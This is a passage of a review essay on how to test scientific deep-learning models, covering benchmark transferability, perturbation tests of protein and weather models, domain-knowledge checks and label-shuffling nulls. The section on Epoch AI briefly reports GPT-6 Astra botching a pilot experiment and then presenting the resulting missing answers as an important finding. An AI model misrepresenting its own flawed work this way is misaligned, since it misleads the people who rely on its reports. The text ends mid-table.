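O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (*PLOS Biology*) that a benchmark score predicts performance in use only if the test data vary in the same way as the data in use. This almost never happens in an open-ended task. For example, an animal in front of an automatic wildlife camera can appear at any distance and angle, against any background and among other species, and no test set can cover all the combinations. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that until someone finds a better kind of benchmark, the only reliable test is on data from the intended use.

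Their most striking example is a network trained on more than 3 million wildlife photographs from 18 studies across the United States. Its accuracy was about 97% on data like its training data but as low as about 36% on other datasets from the same region. They also cite work on the posture of birds in flocks, where the models with the best benchmark scores were not the most accurate when researchers checked the results by hand. They want developers to publish their test images, state the conditions under which a score should hold, and provide online tools that let users try a model on their own labelled data.

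The evidence supports O'Shea-Wheller and Murray on absolute scores. Accuracy fell by more than ten points even on the rebuilt ImageNet test, which was designed to match the original. Their argument is weaker for model rankings, including in their own field. When Miller and colleagues tested wildlife models on images from cameras in new places, benchmark accuracy accounted for most of the differences between pretrained models, though for only about half of the differences between models trained from scratch. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray also cite *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), which found that accuracy dropped by 4 to 10 points on new images. But that paper also reports smaller drops for newer models with higher scores, which is evidence that the benchmark had been tracking real improvement.

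A small set of labelled local data is enough to detect a large failure. On 100 labelled local photographs, an accuracy of 36% has a standard deviation of about five points, so chance could not explain the gap between it and 97%. Choosing between two good models takes more photographs. If they disagree on a tenth of the photographs and one is two points better, it takes about 1,000 to distinguish the difference from chance. A team with few labelled examples can therefore use benchmark rankings to draw up a shortlist and local data to check the accuracy of the models on it. If the team suspects that a shortcut has reversed, the shortlist should also include models with lower benchmark scores that use different evidence, because the models ranked highest on the benchmark may do worst locally.

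### Index scores and real work

For general-purpose language models, the new setting is often paid work. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index and also tests models on tasks from its own office, which it grades against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, including the two with the highest index scores.

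A month earlier, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to an employee's work. They also found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that need judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

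A single index can also hide differences between the benchmarks it combines. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower in software engineering (164 to 167).

Epoch's October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), all from one organisation. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used a broader benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, although it did badly at software engineering. Which model is better depends on the work, so a company choosing between the leading models has good reason to grade them on its own tasks.

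## Changing the input in ways whose effect science predicts

Grading a model on a user's own tasks shows only how often it is right. An input-change test can help show which parts of the input its answers depend on. Researchers take an input the model handles correctly, change something whose effect the field already understands, and check whether the output changes as it should. They don't need new labelled data, because the expected answer comes from theory or earlier experiments.

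### How to run the test

A researcher first confirms that the model gets an unmodified input right, since its response to a change means little if the original answer was wrong. The researcher then chooses a change and, before running the model on the changed input, writes down the response that science predicts, with its size if possible. After making only that change, the researcher compares the two outputs, allowing for how much the output varies between runs on the same input with different random seeds.

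Some changes to the input should alter the model's output, and others should not. In the invented scanner example, erasing the real sign of disease from an image should change the diagnosis, but erasing the scanner's mark should not.

| Model | Erase the mark (answer should stay) | Erase the sign (answer should change) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the sign | Stays | Changes |
| Follows the mark | Changes | Stays |
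| Always answers "disease" | Stays | Stays |
| Changes its answer after any edit | Changes | Changes |

The last two models are useless, yet each passes one of the tests. Only the model that follows the sign passes both.

### Ruining a protein's binding site

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, applied this method to four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a negatively charged tail of three phosphate groups, and positively charged amino acids in the protein's binding pocket hold the tail in place. All four models put ATP in the right position in the unmodified protein, with errors ranging from 0.2 Å for AlphaFold 3 to 2.2 Å for RoseTTAFold All-Atom.

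The team then replaced the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP, in three ways. Glycine, which has almost no side chain, removes the contacts that hold ATP. Phenylalanine has a bulky, water-repelling ring, so 11 of them should fill the pocket and push ATP out. For the third version, the team chose substitutes with opposite properties, using the Miyata distance between two amino acids:

$$d = \sqrt{(\Delta p/\sigma_p)^2 + (\Delta v/\sigma_v)^2}$$

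Here Δ*p* is the difference in polarity, Δ*v* is the difference in volume, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding difference. For example, small alanine was replaced with bulky tryptophan, at a distance of 4.23.

In other tests, Masters and colleagues changed the ligand. They replaced ATP's negative tail with groups carrying one, two or three positive charges, which the positive pocket should repel. For a different protein, glucose dehydrogenase, they added methyl groups to glucose one at a time. The methyl groups block the hydrogen bonds that hold the sugar and make the sugar too bulky for the pocket. They checked the expected responses with physics-based simulations that estimate the probability that each ligand is bound.

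| Change | Probability bound in simulation | Response of the co-folding models |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 pocket to glycine | 42% (unmodified: 61%) | All four kept ATP in much the same position; RoseTTAFold's error was 2.0 Å |
| CDK2 pocket to phenylalanine | 0% | RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 left ATP entirely inside the pocket; the others still favoured it |
| CDK2 pocket to opposites | 0% | All four left ATP in the pocket with little change |
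| ATP tail to one positive charge | 0% | Little change in any model |
| ATP tail to three positive charges | 0% | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out; the others barely moved it |
| One methyl group on glucose | 81% (unmodified: 91%) | Chai-1 moved the sugar out; the others barely changed |
| Glucose fully methylated | 0% | Chai-1 kept it out; AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold had gradually moved it to a nearby spot; Boltz-1 left it close to the original site |

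The phenylalanine and opposite-property tests are the strongest evidence that the models do not work out positions from physical forces. Several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. The glycine result is weaker evidence, because ATP can still touch the protein's backbone and nothing blocks its way in, so a model that leaves it there isn't clearly wrong. In the glucose test, Masters and colleagues describe Chai-1's immediate response as the expected one, but in their own simulation the sugar is bound 81% of the time after one methyl group. The three models that barely moved the sugar were closer to the simulation at that step. They should have responded at the second methyl group, when the simulated probability of binding drops to 6%.

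All four models had trained on CDK2 bound to ATP, so the team repeated the pocket tests on a structure that none of them had trained on, the protein MEK1 bound to an inhibitor. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 again kept the ligand in nearly the same place. RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced it even in the unmodified protein, so its response to the changes is not very informative. The team also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand complexes. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, it placed 78% of ligands correctly in the unmodified proteins. After the pocket changes, it still put 42% to 52% in the original position, depending on the change.

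Masters and colleagues suggest that the models' other inputs are partly responsible. Most co-folding models use the protein's own sequence and an alignment, which is a list of related protein sequences from a database. Changing 11 amino acids probably doesn't change the results of the database search, so most of the input stays the same.

### Increasing the number of mutations

A larger change might work if a small one has too little effect on the input. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) changed 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, all published after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff. They chose disruptive substitutions, such as replacing a small water-repelling amino acid with a large polar one, and favoured the middle of the sequence, which is more likely to lie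 in the protein's core. Each version kept the previous version's mutations and added more.

The team compared each result with AlphaFold 3's own prediction for the unmutated protein, to test whether the prediction changed rather than whether it was right. They measured similarity with the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, with scores above 0.5 usually indicating the same overall fold. On average, single-chain proteins kept their predicted fold with 40% of their amino acids changed. Most also kept it when the team deleted 10% of their amino acids, though even one deletion in a critical region can destroy a real protein's fold. The predicted contacts between chains were more sensitive, and about half of the interfaces no longer matched the originals with 20% of the amino acids changed.

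AlphaFold 3's confidence fell slowly. Its average ranking score was 0.73 with 5% of the amino acids changed and 0.62 with 20% changed, still above the 0.6 that users commonly treat as high confidence. Deletions lowered the score faster, from 0.76 at 1% to 0.48 at 10%. A user who relied on the score would therefore often get no warning until the protein was severely damaged.

Feldman and colleagues also report that the most accurate of five candidate structures from AlphaFold 3 had the highest confidence score only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Choosing the wrong structure lowered the TM-score by only about 0.01 on average, so the candidates must often have been nearly alike. In the worst cases, though, it lowered the score by up to 0.17.

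To test the explanation based on alignments, the team searched the database again for every mutated sequence. AlphaFold 3's predictions then changed slightly less than before. ESMFold, which predicts structures without an alignment, mostly stopped predicting the original fold between 20% and 40% mutation. This fits the idea that related sequences keep AlphaFold 3's prediction close to the original fold, but the two models also differ in other ways, and ESMFold is less accurate on ordinary proteins. ESMFold's larger response isn't necessarily correct. A useful further test would be to make the same number of substitutions, using ones that experiments have shown to be harmless, and check that ESMFold still predicts the original fold.

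### Sampling the less likely structures

Proteins move between several shapes, and a single prediction can't show whether a model gives each shape the right probability. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) mapped the probabilities that Boltz-2 gives to different shapes. Boltz-2 starts from random noise and turns it into a structure over many steps, adding a little more noise along the way. Repeated runs produce mainly the common structures, and one with a probability of 0.0025% would appear about once in 40,000 runs.

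Hasyim used transition path sampling, a method from molecular simulation, to reach the rare ones. It takes a completed run, keeps the early steps, and slightly changes the random numbers ξ used in the later ones:

$$\xi' = \rho\,\xi + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;z$$

Here *z* is fresh noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the new run follows the old. If *s* describes the old structure and *s′* the new one, the method accepts the new run with probability

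$$\min\{1,\; e^{V(s)-V(s')}\}$$

The penalty *V* grows for structures that have already been visited often, which pushes the sampling towards rarely visited ones. Weighting each sample by $e^{V(s)}$ afterwards recovers Boltz-2's own probabilities.

In several of Hasyim's comparisons, the input is changed and the expected response comes from crystal structures. Two use p38α, a protein with two drug-binding pockets, and the rest use EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that changes shape as it delivers amino acids to the ribosome.

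| Input | Expected from crystal structures | Boltz-2 |
|---|---|---|
| p38α with the compound 4-FPP | 4-FPP can bind in both pockets | 99.97% in the main pocket |
| The same, plus a drug that fills the main pocket | 4-FPP in the second pocket | 99.99% in the second pocket |
| EF-Tu plus a stand-in for GTP, its fuel molecule | A loop called switch I takes its active shape | 99.95%, compared with 0.15% without the fuel |
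| EF-Tu plus GDP, the spent fuel | The protein opens | 0.0009% open |
| EF-Tu plus GDP and the antibiotic aurodox | Aurodox sits between two parts of the protein | 23% there; 54% at a site 22 Å away |

Boltz-2 responded correctly to the second ligand in p38α and to the fuel molecule in EF-Tu, but the p38α poses are in its training data, so it may have memorised them. Its failure with GDP is harder to justify, because the known crystal structure with GDP is the open form and a physics-based energy calculation found no substantial penalty for that form.

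Boltz-2 generally gave too much probability to one dominant shape. In experiments, the small protein chignolin is unfolded about 45% of the time, but Boltz-2 gave it only a 0.0025% chance of leaving its folded shape. Some evidence suggested that the model had also learned more than its training structures. Without any fuel molecule, EF-Tu passed between its closed and open forms through a half-open shape that is not in the training data. One physics-based energy model had a minimum at that shape, but a second did not. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has learned many plausible shapes but assigns them the wrong probabilities.

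### Disturbing a simulated atmosphere

Weather models offer a clearer case of success. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) examined Pangu-Weather, a deep model trained on global weather from 1979 to 2017. They started from the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. Pangu-Weather would normally make this state change over time, so they subtracted that drift at every step:

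$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - [N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}] + f$$

*N* is the weather model, *x̄* the average atmosphere and *f* any steady forcing, such as added heat. If the atmosphere starts at *x̄* and *f* is zero, nothing changes. Any change must therefore come from the disturbance the researchers add.

They expected the model to fail because nothing in its training prevents a local disturbance from affecting the whole globe at once, which is physically impossible.

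| Disturbance | Known response | Pangu-Weather's response |
|---|---|---|
| Steady heating of part of the tropics by 0.1 °C a day | Nearby winds shift, and waves spread to higher latitudes over days | Both appeared, and the waves grew until day 20 |
| A low-pressure trough high over the winter North Pacific | Storms with fronts develop and spread downstream | They did, along with small polar storms; storms were much weaker in summer conditions |
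| Low pressure at one height, with no wind | Air flows inwards, then the Earth's rotation turns it to circle the low | Inward wind of 5 metres a second after one hour, nearly circling after six |
| A weak low over the subtropical Atlantic | It becomes a hurricane if it is strong enough and the air is moist | It grew if the initial disturbance exceeded about 5 hectopascals; a strong one decayed when humidity was zero |

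The humidity test is particularly informative because hurricanes draw their energy from heat released when water vapour condenses, and Pangu-Weather has no explicit calculation of that heat. The hurricane still failed to develop when Hakim and Masanam removed the vapour. But they chose the four experiments subjectively and did not run a physics-based model for comparison. Their results support the direction and rough timing of the responses, but not their exact size.

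Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, ran a more quantitative test on four newer models. They let each model run freely for 30 days, long enough for its forecast to drift away from the real weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced its temperatures every six hours with values from a reconstruction of the real weather. Temperature, pressure and wind depend on one another, so correcting the temperature should also move the other variables towards their true values. They report that the impact on the variables they did not replace was 52.2% for Prithvi WxC, 46.2% for Aurora, 42.6% for FourCastNet and 20.5% for GraphCast.

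GraphCast became unstable when the team inserted true temperatures at all 37 of its atmospheric levels, and recovered only when they left out the top 11. The models used different numbers of levels, and the reference data for Prithvi WxC also differed, so the ranking doesn't reflect differences in design alone. But GraphCast is a strong forecaster, so the ranking still suggests that forecast accuracy is a poor guide to how a model responds to such changes.

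### Are the altered inputs too unnatural?

The main objection to these tests is that a model may fail on an input that would never occur in ordinary use. A natural protein is unlikely to have a binding pocket made of 11 phenylalanines. Combining true temperatures with a model's incorrect winds also produces an atmosphere unlike any in the training data.

Members of a protein family keep the same fold despite their different sequences, because natural selection has removed the mutations that would ruin it. AlphaFold 3 was trained almost entirely on such stable proteins. A model that ignores many mutations and predicts the family's usual fold will therefore often be right for natural proteins, though not for the ones that Feldman and colleagues made.

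Failure on an unnatural input is therefore good evidence against the claim that a model calculates physical forces, but weaker evidence against its accuracy on natural proteins. Such failures matter most to people who need the prediction to change when the input does, such as a laboratory studying the effect of a mutation, or a protein designer whose software repeatedly edits a sequence and uses AlphaFold's predictions to choose the next edit. If the predicted structure doesn't change, the software can't use it to choose.

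Researchers can partly answer the objection by making changes in small steps. Feldman and colleagues accept that some proteins may tolerate the lightest mutations, but think it very unlikely that tolerance explains the results at 20% or more. In the glucose test, the simulation showed at which step the response should begin, so the models' failure there doesn't depend on the most extreme change. Researchers can also check the expected response by running a trusted method on the same altered input, as Masters and colleagues did.

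A better answer is to use changes with measured effects. Feldman and colleagues took 15 proteins that switch between folds in experiments and mutated the regions known to cause the switch. AlphaFold 3's predictions still changed little until 40% of the amino acids were different. But experiments had identified only where to mutate, and the team chose its own disruptive substitutions, so nobody has measured the structures of those exact mutants. When structures have been measured, they may already be in the training data, as with p38α. The most convincing test would use mutants whose structures researchers solved after the model's training cutoff.

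A model can still respond correctly to an unnatural input. Pangu-Weather did so for an atmosphere with no water vapour, which is at least as strange as a ruined binding pocket. Passing a test so far from the training data is stronger evidence that a model has learned physics than passing one close to it.

### Record-breaking weather as a natural test

Weather sometimes goes beyond the range of the training data on its own, and instruments measure the result. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three leading AI models on events that broke local records set between 1979 and 2017, including 162,751 heat records broken in 2020 alone. The AI models had larger errors than HRES, the leading European physics-based forecast, at nearly all lead times. They predicted too few records, and their errors were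 larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. The AI models give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C and the possible temperatures tomorrow follow a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The temperature will exceed the record on about 16% of such days, and on those days it will average about 41 °C. The best average forecast is 38 °C, which is about 3 °C too low on the record-breaking days. HRES has this problem to a lesser degree because it is one physically possible run, not an average. Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting days by their outcome can mislead, and they got the same result when they selected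 days by the forecast instead, but that test still compares an average with a single run.

Probabilistic models avoid this by producing many possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European physics-based ensemble, a set of runs with slightly different starting conditions. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted about 1.4 records for every one that occurred.

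Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four probabilistic AI models on the same year and measured how far each event went beyond the old record:

$$d = \frac{x - r}{s}$$

Here *x* is the new value, *r* the old record and *s* the usual year-to-year variation in that month's extreme. The AI models' advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew as *d* increased for heat, but for wind it shrank for larger exceedances and longer lead times. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the dataset they treated as the truth could reverse the ranking of the models.

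These records are local, so a model may have trained on similar or more extreme weather elsewhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. It brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city. The highest such total in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and another AI model, AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm, while a third, FuXi, predicted less than 33 mm. The training data included storms of the same type in other regions with as much rain or more. Sun and colleagues found evidence that the successful models had learned from those storms, but none that they had extrapolated from weaker ones near Dubai. An earlier experiment that they describe supports this. A model trained without any strong tropical cyclones could not forecast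 the strongest ones, but a model trained without those from only one ocean basin could.

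## Choosing the domain knowledge to test a representation against

The Dubai storm could be used to test three weather models because instruments had measured the rain. In many fields, such measurements are scarce. A laboratory may have images from only one experiment, but it can still test a model by comparing its internal representation with facts that other methods have established. Suppose a network was trained without information on which proteins work together, yet it represents cells that lack one protein much like cells that lack its partner. This suggests that the network has learned some biology, unless the similarity has a simpler cause.

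A domain-aligned check tests whether a model's representation or behaviour agrees with established knowledge of the field, and it can find faults that a held-out test misses. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) graded 64 models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. All 64 have small reported errors on held-out data. The grading checked each model's outputs for fourteen properties that physics requires of any correct model, which took no new reference calculations. Overall scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.95 out of 1. With extra training, another model's held-out errors fell while its simulations got worse until they failed.

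A model can pass such a check and still be inaccurate. The Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula for how two atoms attract and repel, scored 0.99, higher than any of the 64 models. It is perfectly self-consistent but describes few real materials well.

### Kinds of knowledge

| Kind | Example | What a good model should show |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Cell types, arranged in a tree | Closely related types have similar representations |
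| Known relationships | Proteins that work together | Removing either protein changes a cell's representation in a similar way |
| Ordered process | Stages of an embryo's development | Representations of successive stages lie in the right order |
| Physical quantities | Force and energy | The force on an atom equals the rate at which energy falls as the atom moves |
| Symmetry | A rotated molecule is the same molecule | Its energy stays the same, and the forces rotate with it |

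The expected answer is exact for a symmetry. It is less certain for protein relationships, which curators compile from experiments that contain errors and gaps. Developmental stages are in between, since the order is well known but individual embryos develop at different speeds.

### Has the model already seen the answer?

It is best to test a representation against a reference that was not used in the model's training. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports that distances between cell types in its model match the Cell Ontology, a standard classification of cells. But the developers used that ontology to guide training, so the match mainly confirms that the training worked. According to *Beyond Independent Genes* (2026), GEARS, a model that predicts the effects of gene perturbations, takes as an input the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes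 do. Checking GEARS against the Gene Ontology would therefore be circular.

Domain knowledge can overlap with the training data in less obvious ways. Some protein databases include predicted relationships, and if the predictions come from gene-expression data, a model trained on similar data may simply reproduce them. One way to avoid this is to test against relationships that laboratories discovered after the training data were collected.

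A model's design can also guarantee that it passes a test. The MACE models in Hänseroth and Dreßler's comparison have rotational symmetry built into their arithmetic, so their perfect scores on the rotation test only confirm that the software works. PET, another family of models for atoms, doesn't have this symmetry built in and has to learn it from rotated copies of its training examples, so the test measures how well it did.

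### The level of detail

A label that applies to nearly everything makes a weak test. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, measured the information in a protein's Gene Ontology labels in bits:

$$\text{information} = \log_2 \frac{1}{P}$$

Here *P* is the probability that a protein has those labels. The label "protein binding" carries only 0.15 bits because about 90% of the annotated proteins share it. A label that applied to one protein in a thousand would carry about 10 bits. A model that groups proteins by the rarer label has passed a much harder test.

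The reference can also be coarser than what the model has learned. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) studied ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each representation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded to just two amino acids in a type of enzyme region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It was never wrong on the 45 test examples. It covered only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids but found 100% of the labelled regions. Either count is reasonable, but a team should choose one before seeing the results.

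### Gaps and bias in the reference

Databases contain far more about some genes than others. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* counts more than 1,000 Gene Ontology terms for one human gene, two for another and none for 611 protein-coding genes. Researchers measure this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every gene has the same number of annotations and approaches 1 if a single gene has them all. *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* (Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri, 2018) found that the coefficient for human genes rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017. Phan and colleagues used somewhat different measures and found that inequality remained high from 2013 to 2022. For 36% of the proteins with an experimentally supported molecular function, the only function listed was "protein binding".

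Repeated testing can even produce records of relationships that do not exist. Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, found that proteins tested more often for partners have more recorded partners (correlation 0.57). They then simulated 16,777 proteins with no true interactions and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,700, so each round of testing gives a protein about ten false partners. Because laboratories test a few proteins far more often than the rest, the simulated database contained highly connected "hub" proteins like those in real databases.

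The gaps are also systematic. According to *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, well-studied genes tend to be older in evolutionary terms and active in more tissues. A model that captures only how widely each gene is active could therefore place well-studied genes near one another and appear to have learned their relationships. To guard against this, a team can report results separately for genes with many recorded partners and genes with few. It should also treat an unlisted pair as unknown, because the pair may not have been tested.

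### Fixing the pass mark

Two studies of PET reached opposite verdicts on whether it respects rotation. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, rotated each structure many times, turned the predictions back, and measured how much they varied. The variation was typically 10% of the model's ordinary error for energy and 31% for directly predicted forces. By that standard, the symmetry error in the energy is small. Hänseroth and Dreßler instead compared the deviation *d* with a fixed tolerance λ:

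$$S = e^{-d/\lambda}$$

A deviation equal to λ scores 0.37, and one eight times as large scores 0.0003. Both PET models tested this way scored 0.000 for rotation. Domina and colleagues examined a different trained model, but the results are compatible, because an error can be small beside a model's other errors and still exceed a strict tolerance. The looser standard may be enough for ranking candidate materials. A long simulation may need the stricter one because small errors can build up, although Domina and colleagues cite earlier work in which PET simulations stayed stable.

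The rule for combining several checks also matters. One PET model passed most of the fourteen tests but failed the rotation test completely. Its ordinary average was 0.75, while its geometric mean was 0.11 because a single near-zero score pulls that mean down sharply.

A symmetry test also needs a minimum accuracy requirement, because a model can have a low symmetry error without predicting well. Domina and colleagues found that the symmetry error for part of the predicted stress rose during training. It started low because the untrained network predicted values close to zero, and zero does not change when the molecule is rotated.

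### Shuffling labels within batches

The pass mark for a representation usually depends on a null, which is the score the check gives when the relationship it tests for is absent. Researchers often estimate the null by shuffling the labels and scoring again. In biology, the shuffle has to account for batch effects, which are differences in measurements caused by the laboratory, machine or day.

Suppose a laboratory photographs cells treated with drug A or drug B, taking 100 images of each. It takes 90 images of A and 10 of B on Monday, then 10 of A and 90 of B on Tuesday. Suppose also that a model's representation reflects only the day, perhaps because the lamp was brighter on Monday. The check finds each image's nearest neighbour in the representation and counts how often the two images show the same drug.

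| Labels | Nearest neighbour has the same drug |
|---|---|
| Real | 82% |
| Shuffled across both days | 50% |
| Shuffled within each day | 82% |

When its score is compared with those from the first kind of shuffle, the model seems to have learned a lot about the drugs. The second kind keeps 90 A labels on Monday and 90 B labels on Tuesday, so it preserves any accuracy that comes from the day alone, and the model's advantage over the shuffled scores disappears. In practice, a team repeats this within-batch shuffle perhaps 1,000 times and counts how often a shuffled score matches or beats the real one. If the team has several images of the same sample, it should move their labels together.

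Hayir, Crawford and Lu (2026), in *MorphoHELM*, used this kind of shuffle to examine an existing benchmark for cell images. The benchmark's combined score rewards both biological agreement and the removal of batch effects. The method scVI scored 0.33 against a baseline's 0.29 with the real labels, and it still led by 0.02 to 0.03 with shuffled ones. On the biological part alone, scVI scored 0.31 with real labels and 0.26 to 0.27 with shuffled ones, so most of that score required no knowledge of the treatments.

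Within-batch shuffling can't help if the laboratory photographed all of drug A on Monday and all of drug B on Tuesday, because each batch then contains only one drug. It also misses cues that vary with the treatment within a batch. Laboratories often put a treatment in the same position on every plate, and Hayir and colleagues found that, on one dataset, models did much worse at matching treatments across different positions. *Same Encoder, Different Winner* (2026) found that the background around the cells was related to the treatment within a study, but this signal did not carry over to new batches. A useful second test is to match images only across different batches and plate positions.

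The same method works for other simple explanations. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, had an AI system test 141 hypotheses about how two models of gene expression arrange genes. For one null, the study sorted pairs of genes into groups with similar co-expression (how closely their activity rises and falls together) and similar numbers of connections, then shuffled the relationship labels within each group. About 27 hypotheses passed their first null, but fewer than 15 passed the strictest combination of nulls. About seven of the 141 would pass a 5% threshold by chance.

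### SVC-Probe: telling drugs apart and predicting their effects

*SVC-Probe* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these choices in a study of SubCell, a foundation model for microscope images. The team used images of 462 labelled proteins in one breast-cancer cell line. The cells were untreated or treated with either paclitaxel, which acts on microtubules (the cell's internal scaffolding), or vorinostat, which affects how the cell packs its DNA. The team chose drugs with unrelated mechanisms so that the same proteins standing out under both would suggest an artefact.

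A classifier using SubCell's representations identified the condition (untreated, paclitaxel or vorinostat) with 98.6% accuracy. This requires only that the images differ consistently between conditions. To test whether the representations captured more than that, Chen and colleagues averaged them over each protein's cells and trained a small network to predict the average under a drug from the average without it. They scored each prediction by its cosine similarity to the observed average, so a perfect match scores 1.

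| Prediction | Both drugs in training, new proteins | One drug held out |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.944 | 0.30 |
| No change from untreated cells | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| Same average shift for every protein | 0.921 | 0.914 |
| Simple pixel statistics | 0.912 | −0.049 |

Predicting no effect already scores 0.914, so the network's 0.944 closes only 35% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Like the correlation of raw gene expression, the score is high mainly because treated and untreated cells are similar, so it does not measure agreement on the direction of change.

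The fall to 0.30 is large but hard to attribute to SubCell. With one drug held out, the network had learned from only one other drug, and its input included nothing about how the new drug works. No representation could supply that information. The result does show that the fitted network was far less accurate for a new drug than assuming no change would have been. Chen and colleagues call it a two-drug stress test, not a general benchmark.

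The team also measured how much each protein's neighbours, the proteins with the most similar representations, changed after treatment. If a protein has seven neighbours before treatment and seven after, and four are the same, there are ten distinct neighbours and its turnover is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Turnover was correlated with the network's prediction errors. To find out how strong this correlation would be without a drug, Chen and colleagues split the *untreated* cells into random halves 200 times and compared the halves as if one had been treated. The correlation was 0.213, about as strong as with the real drugs, so the raw correlation is not evidence that the network misses the proteins a drug rearranges.

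After the team subtracted each protein's turnover in the null, which compared random halves of the untreated cells, the correlation was −0.186 for vorinostat and close to zero (−0.043) for paclitaxel. The team regards the vorinostat result as consistent with the drug's known effect on DNA packing. But a separate analysis that adjusted for how far each protein's average had moved gave a correlation of +0.250, so the sign depends on the adjustment. The null is also noisier than the real comparison, because there were only about nine cells per protein and condition, which left four or five in each half. And because it uses only untreated cells, it can't detect a batch difference between treated and untreated images.

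A more direct comparison with known biology was inconclusive. The team named in advance three groups of proteins that vorinostat should affect. These proteins' neighbours changed more under vorinostat than under paclitaxel, but the result missed the usual 5% threshold (7.8% after correction for multiple tests) and was unstable when the team left items out. The images included too few microtubule proteins for a fair test of paclitaxel. The study covered only two drugs and one cell line, so it is more useful for demonstrating the method than for judging SubCell.

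### What a mismatch means

When a representation does not match the reference, the model may be wrong, the reference may be wrong or incomplete, or the two may be different but valid descriptions of the same facts.

Simon and Zou found a case where the reference data was incomplete. One feature of ESM-2 responded strongly to proteins that contain a short pattern called a Nudix box. Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, listed the pattern for all but one of these proteins. A second database, InterPro, listed it for that protein too, so the apparent error was a missing label. But a few confirmed examples do not show how often this happens. To estimate that, a team could look up a random sample of the mismatches in the second database, and do the same for random proteins. If the database listed the pattern for 30% of the mismatches and only 2% of the random proteins, missing labels would be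 a good explanation for many of the mismatches.

In physics, different quantities can describe the same motion. For a weight on a spring with position *x* and velocity *v*, in suitable units, the energy is ½*v*² + ½*x*² and the Lagrangian is ½*v*² − ½*x*². Each leads to the same motion through its own equations, but their values can differ. When the weight is at rest at *x* = 2, the energy is 2 and the Lagrangian is −2. A check that looked only for energy would fail a network that had learned the Lagrangian, even if the network predicted the motion perfectly.

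In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained networks that could learn either description. On textbook problems, what the networks learned resembled one or the other. On less standard problems, only the Lagrangian description still worked in the form the networks could use. Harder problems can therefore distinguish between descriptions that work equally well on easy ones.

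| Explanation for the mismatch | Evidence that would support it |
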